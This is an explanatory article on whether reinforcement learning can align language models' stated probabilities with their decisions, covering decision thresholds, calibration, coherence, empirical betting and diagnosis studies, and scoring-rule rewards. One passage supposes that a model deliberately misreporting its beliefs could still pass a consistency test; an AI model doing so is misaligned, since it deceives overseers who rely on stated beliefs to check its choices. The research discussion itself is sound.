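# Can reinforcement learning on decision tasks make a language model's beliefs and actions cohere?

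## Beliefs, stakes and choices: the terms of the question

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small piece of text. People use such models to estimate how likely an event is, such as a loan default or a student leaving university, and increasingly to choose what to do about it. Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, separates these two tasks. It takes a probability for each outcome and a value for each consequence, and uses them to select an action. A language model produces both the probability and the action as text, and nothing guarantees that the action is consistent with the probability. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give the example of a model that puts an event at 60% and then rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds. Anyone who believed the 60% estimate would want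 that bet, because the average profit per unit staked is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 units.

### Two ways to train a model

Developers build a language model in stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The resulting base model continues text rather than answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A base version of Llama 3.1 supplies the name, then continues with text about senators, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

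That further training mostly takes two forms. In supervised fine-tuning, someone supplies prompts with example answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce those answers. In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, the model produces its own answers, a rule or a second model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write the two as optimisation problems. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the average of −log π(y | x) over the supplied pairs. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward r(x, y) over answers sampled from the model. Either method can also shape the chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many models write before the answer. The *International AI Safety Report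 2026* (2026) describes it as a way of breaking a problem into smaller steps.

This difference matters in practice for decisions. In supervised fine-tuning, an example answer has to contain the right action, so somebody must already know it or have a formula for it. In reinforcement learning, the reward can be as simple as the money a bet brought in, and it doesn't specify how the model should decide to place the bet. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) is the study that trains most directly for agreement between belief and action, but it used supervised fine-tuning. Its example answers combined the model's own earlier probability with the action that followed from it. Its findings therefore apply to reinforcement learning only by analogy.

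### Asking for a belief

Eliciting a belief means asking the model for a probability. In their training study, Yamin and colleagues give the model the facts of a case and ask how likely the event is, without mentioning any action or payoff. They ask five times and average the answers, because these vary between runs. They ask for the decision in a separate conversation, with the same facts plus the costs. With human subjects, stating a belief can influence the choice that follows. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that separate conversations remove this problem for a model.

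Li, He and Li (2026) note in *Beyond Calibration* that a language model has no single probability for an answer. A researcher can read the probability the model assigns to the token "yes" or ask the model to state a probability in its reply, and the two can disagree. The elicited belief is the stated probability, because that is what a user sees and acts on.

It is harder to tell whether the figure reflects anything the model "really" believes. Wilder, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a co-author of several of these papers, argues in an essay that it makes sense to ascribe beliefs to a system when doing so, and assuming the system is at least roughly rational, helps an observer predict its behaviour. On that view, a stated probability with no bearing on the model's choices would be a poor candidate for its belief.

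### The decision threshold

In one case from the training study, a model must decide whether a university should offer academic support to a 27-year-old student with no scholarship who passed none of nine courses in the first two semesters. The prompt sets a penalty of 100 for support that turns out to be unnecessary and 1,000 for failing to step in before a dropout. These figures are the supplied utilities.

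Write p for the probability that the student drops out, c_FP for the cost of a false positive (acting when the event would not have happened) and c_FN for the cost of a false negative (holding back when it does happen). Acting is a mistake only if the student would have stayed, and holding back is a mistake only if the student leaves, so:

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × c_FP

expected cost of holding back = p × c_FN

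The two are equal when p × (c_FP + c_FN) = c_FP, that is, at

p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

This is the decision threshold. Acting has the lower expected cost when the probability is above it, and holding back does when the probability is below it. For the student, the threshold is 100 / (100 + 1,000) = 0.091. A model that puts the chance of dropout at 20% should therefore intervene, even though it gives the student an 80% chance of staying, because acting has an expected cost of 0.8 × 100 = 80 and holding back has one of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, took the essence of the subject to be that it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. *The threshold model revisited* traces a medical version of the rule to Pauker and Kassirer, in which the threshold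 is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good.

The 1,000 must be a net cost, meaning how much worse off the university is if it holds back than if it steps in. If 1,000 were the whole loss from a dropout, and support prevented that loss for a fee of 100, the net cost of a miss would be 900 and the threshold would be 0.1. Elkan warns against this kind of mistake, because measuring costs from different baselines can make the entries in a cost table contradictory.

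The threshold for acting depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so very different wordings, called framings, can pose the same decision. Smolin and Wilder point out that an instruction to act above 33%, a statement that misses are twice as bad as false alarms, and a bet at 2:1 odds are equivalent for someone who minimises expected loss. The student's case could equally be framed as a bet that loses 100 if the student stays and wins 1,000 if the student leaves.

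A single choice reveals little about the belief behind it. With the threshold at 0.091, a model whose belief is 20% and a model whose belief is 90% both intervene. Varying the penalties for a miss and a false alarm narrows the range of beliefs that could explain a model's choices, which is one reason the training study poses each case with five pairs of penalties. At 20%, a model should still intervene when the penalty for a miss is five times that for a false alarm (threshold 0.167), but not when the penalties are equal (threshold 0.5).

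### Where a decision can go wrong

Suppose one in five students with this record drops out, so the right figure is 20%. A model asked only for the probability might give 4%. When shown the costs, it gives 4% again and holds back, which is the correct choice at 4%. Yamin and colleagues, in their paper on elicited beliefs, say that a decision maker can hold inaccurate beliefs "in good faith". The phrase fits here because the model's choice follows correctly from its belief, and the remedy is better forecasting.

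Another model gives a student a 20% chance of dropping out when the prompt contains only the student's record, but 5% once the prompt mentions the price of support. This is belief distortion, because nothing about the student has changed. The estimate could just as easily jump to 60% because a dropout is expensive. That would be hard to notice from the model's actions, since it would intervene, which is also the right choice at 20%. Two runs of the same prompt will differ somewhat anyway, so a shift is evidence of distortion only if it is larger than that noise.

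A model can also give 20% both times and still hold back, in which case its action does not follow from its belief. Perhaps it treated 50% as the cut-off, or attached each cost to the wrong mistake. In some cases the model may compare 80 with 200 in its chain of thought, conclude that support costs less, and still answer that it would hold back. Researchers call this a knowing-doing gap.

The model at 4%, the model that slid to 5% and the model that stayed at 20% all made the same choice, so they can't be told apart by the choice alone. Asking for a probability alongside the action helps, but not enough. Belief-action consistency means that the model chooses the action implied by its own stated belief and the supplied utilities. The training study checks this against the belief that the model reports together with its decision, so the model that slid to 5% and held back passes. Its shift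 can be detected only by comparing that belief with the one it gave before the costs appeared.

### Accuracy, calibration, coherence, consistency

Four properties are easy to confuse, because each of them sounds like having good beliefs.

| Property | What has to agree with what |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Stated probabilities with what happens, case by case |
| Calibration | Stated probabilities with frequencies: events put at 70% happen about 70% of the time |
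| Probabilistic coherence | Probabilities for related events with one another, under the rules of probability |
| Belief-action consistency | The action with the stated belief, given the supplied utilities |

At a university where 20% of students leave, a model that gives every student a 20% chance of leaving is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling who needs help. If a model instead gives 70% to each student who goes on to leave and 30% to each who stays, it separates the two groups without error. It is still poorly calibrated, because every student it gives a 70% chance of leaving does leave.

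Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, call a set of probabilities coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Equivalently, no one could build a Dutch book, a set of bets at those odds with a guaranteed profit. Coherence does not depend on outcomes. They point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent, and the same is true of a model that gives zero for every dropout.

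Calibration does not guarantee coherence either. Li and colleagues describe a system that gives a probability of 0.7 that a claim is supported and 0.6 that the same claim is not supported. They stress that good calibration on one form of a question does not establish agreement across forms. A model can even be calibrated on both forms and still give contradictory probabilities. Suppose that half of the students leave at a rate of 10% and the other half at a rate of 30%. When asked whether a student will leave, the model gives 20% for everyone, which matches the overall rate. When asked whether a student will stay, it gives 90% for the first half and 70% for the second, which matches the rate in each half. For each student in the first half, the two answers add up to 110%.

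These properties of a model's probabilities don't determine its actions. A model with accurate, calibrated and coherent probabilities could still refuse support to everyone. Conversely, a model that gives 0.7 to "leaves" and 0.6 to "stays" has incoherent probabilities, but if the costs are equal, it could act on whichever event the prompt names and be consistent with its probability for that event each time. Consistent actions also don't guarantee good results. If a model gives a student a 20% chance of leaving, paying 100 for support is the right decision given that belief and the costs, even though the student will usually turn out not to have needed it.

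### The prompt's costs and the model's own goals

So far, the prompt has supplied every cost. If the university reversed the figures, to 1,000 for unneeded support and 100 for a missed dropout, the threshold would move to 0.909. A consistent model that put the chance of dropout at 20% would then not offer support. It would be skilfully applying someone else's valuation. Having stable goals of its own is a separate property, which would require the model to weigh outcomes in much the same way across many situations, including those where the prompt doesn't specify how to weigh them.

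In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) first leave the costs out of the prompt, record the model's beliefs and choices, and infer the costs that would best explain those choices. If a model offered support to every student it thought more than 30% likely to drop out, and to nobody below that threshold, it would be acting as though a missed dropout cost 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3 times, as much as an unneeded intervention. The researchers then put a cost function into the prompt and check whether the implied costs move to match it.

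Under the university's figures, a model that does not intervene when the chance of dropout is 20% makes a mistake. The same choice would be correct for someone who considered a missed dropout less than four times as bad as an unneeded intervention. One decision therefore cannot show whether the model compared the options incorrectly or its choice reflects a different weighting of outcomes from the university's. Wilder observes that sufficiently strange beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour. A claim that a model has goals therefore requires regularity across many choices and some standard of what a rational agent would do.

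### Does the training carry over, and is it wise?

A model trained on student cases might learn to compare expected costs, or it might learn to intervene whenever a large number appears near the word "dropout". Both strategies give the right answer when the chance of dropout is 20%. At 5%, intervening has an expected cost of 95 and not intervening has an expected cost of 50, but a model using the shortcut would still intervene. Without evidence of transfer, meaning improvement on cases, subject areas or framings absent from training, a high score on the training tasks is compatible with either strategy.

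Even if the training carried over perfectly, it might not be a good idea. A model that acts on its stated beliefs gives its overseers something to check. Yamin and colleagues mention a medical assistant that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. Its developer would want to know whether it was too sure of the diagnosis or was treating the questions as a burden on the patient. If its stated belief really governed its choice, that belief would help the developer tell. But reliably turning beliefs into well-chosen actions is also part of what makes any agent effective, whatever its goals. Training a model to act on costs given in a prompt might only teach it to follow instructions, or it might help to form goals that no prompt supplied.

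## How far language models act on the probabilities they state

Training can be credited with making a model's actions follow its beliefs only if they did not already. Experiments from 2024 to 2026 appear to disagree on whether they did. In one, some well-known models bet against their own forecasts more often than with them. In another, a single stated probability predicted most of the strongest models' choices. The experiments differed in the models, the way of asking and the task, and each difference explains part of the disagreement.

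### What makes an answer a belief

Wilder ascribes beliefs to a model because doing so helps to predict its behaviour, a reason that belongs to a philosophical account called interpretationism. Smolin and Wilder cite a version from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in which having beliefs and desires is nothing more than behaving in ways that ascribing them successfully predicts, so nobody needs to find the belief inside the model.

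Predictability alone is too weak a standard for attributing beliefs. A program that declines every bet is perfectly predictable, but an observer can't use its refusals to assign it one probability rather than another. The assumption of rationality therefore matters, and Wilder, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, takes it to include believing what the agent ought to, given its information and purposes. Savage's theorem, a classical result in decision theory, makes this idea exact. It shows that someone whose preferences among uncertain prospects meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility under some probability distribution. Wilder suggests calling that distribution the agent's belief.

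Researchers can therefore check a stated probability against the one the model's choices imply. A hospital would want to know whether a model that states a probability of 20% bases its recommendations on that figure, even if the model has no beliefs. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every successful prediction and still deny that a language model believes anything.

### Bets that contradict forecasts

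In an early experiment, *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and a Mistral model to answer questions about causation, rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and name fair betting odds for their answers. A model that is 90% sure should name odds of 9:1. Given a short version of the question, GPT-4o named 1:1, the odds for a coin toss, 81% of the time. The other two models' odds were not significantly associated with their confidence scores. But a model that answers 1:1 so often has probably misunderstood the question, so the result is weak evidence about whether it would act on its confidence.

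Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, had seven models place the bets themselves, from small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had $100, saw a market price and had to maximise a utility function. Under linear utility every extra dollar is worth the same, whereas under logarithmic utility an extra dollar is worth less the more money one already has.

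The two functions imply very different bets. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens costs m, and the bettor's probability p is higher than m. A bettor who stakes a fraction f of their money ends up with 1 − f + f/m times the original sum if the event happens, and 1 − f times that sum if it doesn't.

expected final sum = 1 + f × (p/m − 1)

This grows with f, so a bettor with linear utility stakes everything on even a slight disagreement with the market. A bettor with logarithmic utility maximises

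p × log(1 − f + f/m) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

which peaks at f = (p − m)/(1 − m), a rule known as the Kelly criterion. If the market prices heads at 0.25 and the coin is fair, the linear bettor puts all $100 on heads and the logarithmic bettor puts $33.

Pal and colleagues used this coin toss as a warm-up, scoring each bet by its distance from the best one, where 0 is perfect and 200 means staking everything on the wrong side. GPT-4o and both Gemini models scored 0 every time. Only Gemma 2 9B ever chose the wrong side. So most of the models could do the arithmetic when the probability was obvious. (The logarithmic prompt did contain a faulty example. For someone who puts Yes at 15% when the market has it at 25%, it gives the right stake as $13.30 on No, but the formula gives $40.)

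The main experiment replaced the coin with 366 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, all of which opened after the models' training data ended. Without mentioning a market, the researchers asked each model to state a probability. They also asked it to answer true or false, and measured the probabilities it assigned to the tokens "T" and "F". They then showed the model the market's probability and asked for a bet. No model placed more than 79% of its bets on the side its own forecast favoured, under any utility function or way of asking. The GPT models bet on the wrong side more than half the time. Under logarithmic utility, most models would have come closer to the best bet, given their own beliefs, by not betting at all.

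### Whether the market price explains it

One objection to this design is that the market price is itself evidence. A sensible forecaster who had said 70% and then learned that a crowd said 45% would move towards the crowd, and would be right to bet less than the original forecast implied. The prompt discourages this by calling the market inefficient and telling the model to form its own estimate, but the model can already see the price when it forms that estimate.

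The objection accounts for the size of bets better than their direction. Let b be the forecast before the model sees the price, and suppose that afterwards the model averages the two, giving its own forecast a weight w between 0 and 1:

revised belief − m = w × b + (1 − w) × m − m = w × (b − m)

The revised belief is closer to the price but on the same side of it. With an original belief b of 0.70, a price m of 0.454 and equal weights, the revised belief is 0.577. The Kelly stake falls from $45 to $23, and the distance score counts the $22 difference as an error even though the bettor did nothing wrong. The bet is still on Yes, and a bettor with linear utility should still stake everything.

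Something else must flip the direction of the bet. Seeing the price might lead a model to revise its forecast past that price, as when a forecaster at 30% sees 45%, notices a misread deadline and settles on 60%. Small random shifts could also flip some bets when the forecast is close to the price, since the prompt requires a bet and the match rate treats a forecast one point from the price the same as one forty points away. Neither explanation fits the other results well. Pal and colleagues report that models often bet against forecasts they had made with high confidence. They also found a correlation of around 90% between each model's betting directions under the two utility functions. Bets that consistent don't look like noise. Something other than the forecast was influencing them, perhaps a new estimate formed after seeing the price, or a habit such as backing the outcome with the lower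 market price.

The published comparison uses only the earlier forecast, so the 79% ceiling covers both changed beliefs and actions that ignore the belief. Comparing the bet with a probability stated in the same conversation would help to distinguish the two.

### Searching for answers and standing by them

The same researchers ran two tests that involve no market. In one, models answered 400 trivia questions and could call a search tool, which the prompt described as reliably correct and for use only when unsure. A model could reasonably start searching below 50% confidence or below 90%, so the researchers measured only whether searches became rarer as confidence rose. They sorted the questions into ten confidence bands and computed a rank correlation, which would be +1 if every step up in confidence came with fewer searches. The correlations were mostly positive but moderate, and they were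 close to zero for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities.

In the other test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. The user's objection is evidence, just as a market price is, but a consistent model should give up an answer more readily when it was less confident in it. The score depends only on that ordering. When confidence was measured by token probabilities, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and GPT-4o mini 0.88, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44 and Llama 0.04.

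The work first appeared in November 2025 as *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, which had a test of Bayesian updating in place of the current search test. Models gave a probability before and after seeing new evidence, and the second probability differed from the correct update of the first by up to 30% on average. This test measured whether the models' beliefs were coherent with each other, not whether the models acted on them.

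Better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. Across the tests, the correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17, and the correlation between task performance and consistency averaged 0.51. With only seven models, chance could easily produce correlations of that size. Consistency averaged 0.61 when the researchers measured confidence by repeated sampling, as the share of 100 answers that agreed, and 0.36 when they used the probabilities the models stated. But they used sampling only in the user-challenge test and stated probabilities only in the other two, so this is partly a comparison of tasks.

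Pal and colleagues think that all of their methods may fail to capture the belief a model acts on. They find it equally plausible that the model has no fixed belief to capture.

### When a choice reveals more than the stated probability

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, by Yamin and colleagues, presents a way to test a model's stated beliefs without telling the model what to value. Suppose a model gives 200 patients the same 20% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses the disease in 100 of them and clears the other 100. If 30 of the diagnosed patients and 10 of the cleared patients turn out to be ill, the model's choices separated sick patients from healthy ones better than its probabilities did. The model used information about the patients that its stated probability left out.

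An agent that really acted on the 20% could not do this, whatever it wanted. One that dreads missing a case might diagnose everyone above 10%, and one that dreads false alarms might wait for 60%. Either would treat all 200 patients alike. An agent that sometimes chooses at random would toss the same weighted coin for each of them. In symbols, let B be the belief, θ the true state of the patient and q_a(B) the probability of taking action a at that belief. The agent doesn't know θ, and the facts of the case affect its action only through B, so

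Pr(a | B, θ) = q_a(B) = Pr(a | B)

Once B is known, the action carries no further information about θ. Changing the utilities changes the function q_a, but it still depends only on B. Yamin and colleagues show that the result also holds under prospect theory, a model of human choice in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and distort probabilities.

The derivation assumes that utilities depend only on the action and the outcome, not on other facts about the patient. A model that diagnosed older patients more readily because it treated their illnesses as more urgent would fail the test if older patients were also ill more often. The researchers accept this because no experiment of this kind could distinguish such a preference from a belief. Without the assumption, any behaviour would pass the test.

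A model could also pass by stating random numbers and acting at random. The researchers therefore added a second condition. As the stated probability rises, the model's choices must shift towards the actions that are more valuable when the disease is present. Both conditions hold if and only if some roughly rational agent could hold the stated beliefs and behave exactly as the model does. A model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could still satisfy both.

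They tried this on structural heart disease, diabetes, and crying and fever in young children, with 200 cases each. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. To measure any violation, they predicted the true outcome first from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the action together. The table gives the percentage by which adding the action reduced the squared error.

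| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | about 30 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |

A separate statistical test found some leftover information in all 16 combinations of model and disease. The amount was mostly small for the stronger models, except on heart disease, where DeepSeek R1 had 22% compared with its average of 5%. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove the leftover information. Choices shifted in the right direction more dependably, clearly doing so in nine combinations and clearly shifting the wrong way in one, Llama on fever.

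These tests can miss an error that matters a great deal for training. A model that always uses 50% as its cut-off, whatever penalties the prompt sets, can pass both conditions because its actions still depend only on its belief. Noise can also make a coherent model fail. If its reports vary from run to run, or it rounds 17% and 23% to 20%, its actions will carry some information that the imprecise reports omit.

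### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder account for that imprecision. They treat a model's belief as a hidden number z between 0 and 1, and each of the model's answers as a noisy reflection of z. They aim to infer z from some of the answers and use it to predict the others.

The study used three sets of 500 cases: patients who might need screening for chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social-science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. The model got 16 questions about each case. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One of these did not specify the stakes, and the remaining 12 expressed each of four decision thresholds, from 5% to 33.3%, in three equivalent ways: as a cut-off, a bet and a ratio of error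 costs.

For each decision question j, they fitted a curve for the probability of saying yes:

logit Pr(yes) = α_j + β_j × logit(z), with β_j > 0

Here logit(z) is the logarithm of the odds z/(1 − z). The condition on β_j means a stronger belief can only make "yes" more likely. The curve crosses 50% where logit(z) = −α_j/β_j. This is the threshold the model uses in practice, which may differ from the one in the prompt. Setting the average stated probability equal to z fixes the scale. The method has too few free parameters to fit arbitrary behaviour. When the researchers allowed a second hidden number or more flexible curves, the predictions barely improved.

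The concordance index, which is the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order, was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable of the nine models tested. Guessing would score 0.5. Predicting from a single stated probability gave more than 90% of the above-chance performance of predicting from all the other answers together. Predictions also stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the curves on two framings and tested them on the third, or did the same with two subjects and another. Weaker models did much worse on all these measures, although even their choices tended to move in the right direction as z rose.

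A model can have high concordance without belief-action consistency. Suppose a model accepts bets only when its belief is above 25%, although the odds call for accepting above 10%. Its belief perfectly predicts its choices, but those choices are often wrong given the odds in the prompt. Smolin and Wilder plotted the fitted thresholds for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra, and GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds. The weaker models used different thresholds for equivalent framings, an effect that had largely disappeared in the strongest models. The weaker models also often required a higher probability before accepting a bet. This could be risk aversion, which Smolin and Wilder don't insist on calling irrational.

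Smolin and Wilder also checked whether decisions held information about the outcome beyond the inferred belief, much as in the medical tests. For capable models, this extra information was below 5% of the outcome's overall frequency. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 5% average for GPT-5 in the table above, because the scales differ and they infer the belief from all 16 answers, which gives a better summary than any one report.

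### A new conversation can mean a new belief

Wilder asks whether a model's belief belongs to the trained network, the network with a particular set of instructions, or a single conversation. The answer matters for any experiment that measures the belief in one conversation and the action in another.

Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five chains of reasoning about each of 30 cases per subject, then drew five probabilities from each chain. About half of the variation in a model's probabilities for the same case came from differences between the chains. Decisions were generally easier to predict, sometimes much easier, when the probability and the decision followed the same chain. Probabilities from a different chain still helped predict decisions, so conversations with the same model have a good deal in common.

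Some disagreement between a forecast and a later bet is therefore to be expected, even from a model that acts faithfully on whatever it has just worked out. Asking several times and averaging the answers reduces this disagreement. Asking for the belief and the action together removes it, but the model may then choose a probability to suit its action, or an action to suit its stated probability.

### Accepting jobs and declining to answer

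Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Before each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined, all in the same conversation. It then saw the outcome of any contract it had accepted. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

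Every model overestimated its chance of success, even after repeated failures, but its decisions were roughly rational given those estimates. GPT-4.1 kept predicting success and accepting contracts, and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only a little but soon accepted only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. These models lost money mostly because of bad forecasts, the kind of error described earlier as holding inaccurate beliefs in good faith.

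Barkan and colleagues count a model's choices as rational if they fit its beliefs and some set of preferences, though perhaps not the preferences of the person who offered the contract. Someone who cares only about expected dollars would have a 50% threshold for accepting a job. The researchers instead estimated a utility function for each model from its choices, which allows for risk aversion. A model that weighs a one-dollar loss twice as heavily as a one-dollar gain has a threshold of 67%, and may turn down a job it estimates it has a 60% chance of completing. The researchers also switched off hidden reasoning, because otherwise a model could have solved the task before estimating its chances.

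*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a less favorable result for a closely related choice, whether to answer a question or abstain. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and abstaining scores zero, answering is worthwhile only above 90% confidence. Models kept answering under high penalties even when their stated confidence was too low to justify it. Their stated confidence was informative enough that a simple rule applied afterwards, abstaining whenever it was too low, would have avoided large losses.

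### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Strongest models tested | Source of the belief | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Token probabilities, repeated sampling or a stated number | Bet at a displayed price; search or answer; keep or drop an answer |
| Barkan and colleagues | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Stated number, in the same conversation as the choice | Accept or decline a contract |
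| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5 | Stated number, in a separate conversation | Diagnose, rule out or defer |
| Smolin and Wilder | GPT-5.6 Terra | One stated number, or an inference from many answers | Yes-or-no decisions, mostly with explicit stakes |

Differences between model generations explain much of the disagreement. The betting study's open models were small and date from 2024, and Smolin and Wilder also found noisy choices and strong framing effects among weaker models, so the two studies don't conflict on those models. But GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro bet perfectly on a coin and still often bet against their forecasts on Metaculus, so lack of betting skill can't be the whole explanation.

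How researchers obtain the belief also matters. A model that must answer true or false in a single token cannot reason first, but it can reason before the bet that follows. In Smolin and Wilder's study, models reasoned before every answer. Yet the betting failures also appeared when models stated probabilities after an analysis.

The remaining explanation is the task. Models' actions best match their stated probabilities when the question gives two plain options and spells out the stakes. The match is worse when something in the prompt competes with the model's own estimate, like a market price or an insistent user, and when one option is a strong habit. Language models nearly always answer, which may be why high penalties did so little to stop them. None of the experiments in the table isolates habit as the cause, but it would explain how the same kind of model can apply a 10% threshold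 to a kidney patient and ignore a 90% threshold when deciding whether to answer.

### How much improvement came without special training

For one-off, yes-or-no decisions with explicit stakes, most of the gap between stated probabilities and actions has closed in the strongest models, though nobody in these studies trained them specifically to close it. Smolin and Wilder provide the best evidence, because they put the same questions to weak and strong models and found that predictability, resistance to framing and adherence to the stated threshold all improved with general capability. No comparable series exists for the Metaculus bets or for abstention. Longer tasks are harder to judge from these results, because a model that makes many choices in a row, as in repeated gambles (bandit problems), can show a knowing-doing gap that a single decision would miss. All of these studies test what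 models write, while researchers who probe a model's internal activity are looking for a different kind of evidence about its beliefs.

Some of the improvement across generations attributed to "capability alone" may be a by-product of reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers put their stronger models through a great deal of further training, and DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to develop R1's reasoning. Comparing finished models can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of size or pre-training.

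Changing the prompt can also change these measurements. When Pal and colleagues told small open models to state their confidence after each answer, consistency under user challenges rose by 0.19 on a scale from −1 to +1 when measured by repeated sampling, but by only 0.01 when measured by token probabilities. An experiment that trains a small model to act on its beliefs should therefore show more than an improvement over the same model with an ordinary prompt. Yamin and colleagues measured the gains in their training study against the untrained models' error rates, but a better prompt or a stronger model might achieve some of the same improvement. Training also has little left to correct on decisions where the strongest models already act close to the stated threshold.

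## Rewarding forecasts and bets

Suppose a model reads a student's record, states the probability that the student will drop out, and then decides whether to offer support. A reward that depends on only one of these outputs, the probability or the decision, can't directly correct errors in the other. Training one may still change the other, because the same network produces both, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

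### What three simple rewards teach

Developers train most reasoning models with a correctness reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model also states a confidence q, and let p be the probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, which doesn't depend on q. The model maximises this reward by giving the answer most likely to be right, whether it states 5% or 100% confidence, and it never loses reward by guessing.

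A proper scoring rule makes the reward depend on q. The best-known one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast q and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event with true probability p:

expected Brier score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Lower scores are better, so the reward is the negative of the score. The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when q = p. The "true probability" is the frequency among cases the model can't tell apart. If one in five students with a certain record leaves, reporting 20% earns the highest average reward, even though each student either leaves or stays. Nobody has to know the 20% in advance, because computing the reward requires only the forecast and the outcome.

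A model learns much less from a bet at one fixed price. Suppose a ticket costs 0.5 and pays 1 if the student leaves. If the chance of that is p, buying earns p − 0.5 on average, so it is best to buy when p is above 50% and otherwise decline. A model that puts the chance at 51% and one that puts it at 99% will both buy, and so earn the same.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested a similar bet in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their model received a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for declining to answer, so answering had a higher expected reward than declining only above 50% confidence. After training, they told the model to answer every question and state its confidence. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into bands by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The error was 31 percentage points, compared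 with 37 for a model trained on correctness alone and 3 for a model whose reward included the Brier score.

### Bets at every price add up to a scoring rule

One fixed price fails because it tests only one decision threshold, and varying the price removes the problem. Scale the two costs so that they add up to 1. At threshold t, a false alarm then costs t and a miss costs 1 − t. (The student's 100 and 1,000 become 0.091 and 0.909.) Suppose the model acts whenever its probability q is above t. If the event happens, the model loses 1 − t at every threshold above q, so its average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

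∫ from q to 1 of (1 − t) dt = (1 − q)²/2

If the event doesn't happen, the model loses t at every threshold below q:

∫ from 0 to q of t dt = q²/2

A model that gives a student a 20% chance of leaving has an average loss of 0.32 if the student leaves and 0.02 if the student stays. Each loss is half the Brier score.

The same calculation works for tickets. A ticket at price t earns y − t, so a model that buys at every price below q earns on average

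∫ from 0 to q of (y − t) dt = qy − q²/2 = ½ × [y − (q − y)²]

Bets at evenly spread prices therefore reward the same q as the Brier score. Other spreads of prices correspond to other scoring rules. If a range of prices has no bets, the rewards can't distinguish between beliefs within that range. For example, if every price lay between 5% and 33%, no bet could distinguish a belief of 40% from one of 90%.

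Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove a general version of this result for a quiz in which a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Answering has a positive expected score only when confidence is above t. Averaging the score over all values of t, with some positive weight on each, gives a reward whose expected value is highest for honest confidence. The weight 2(1 − t) gives exactly twice the ticket profit above.

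The equivalence assumes that a formula turns q into bets. If the model places the bets itself, the reward trains the price at which it switches from buying to declining, but not the probability it states when asked. Such a model could bet perfectly at every price and still answer "50%" to every direct question. A model trained with a scoring rule could instead state accurate probabilities but bet badly.

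A model also learns more slowly from bets than from scored forecasts. If a bet that pays 1 costs 0.9, a model that thinks the event is 20% likely and a model that thinks it is 60% likely will both decline, so the bet doesn't reward either belief over the other. Their Brier scores would differ whether or not the event happened.

### Adding confidence to a correctness reward

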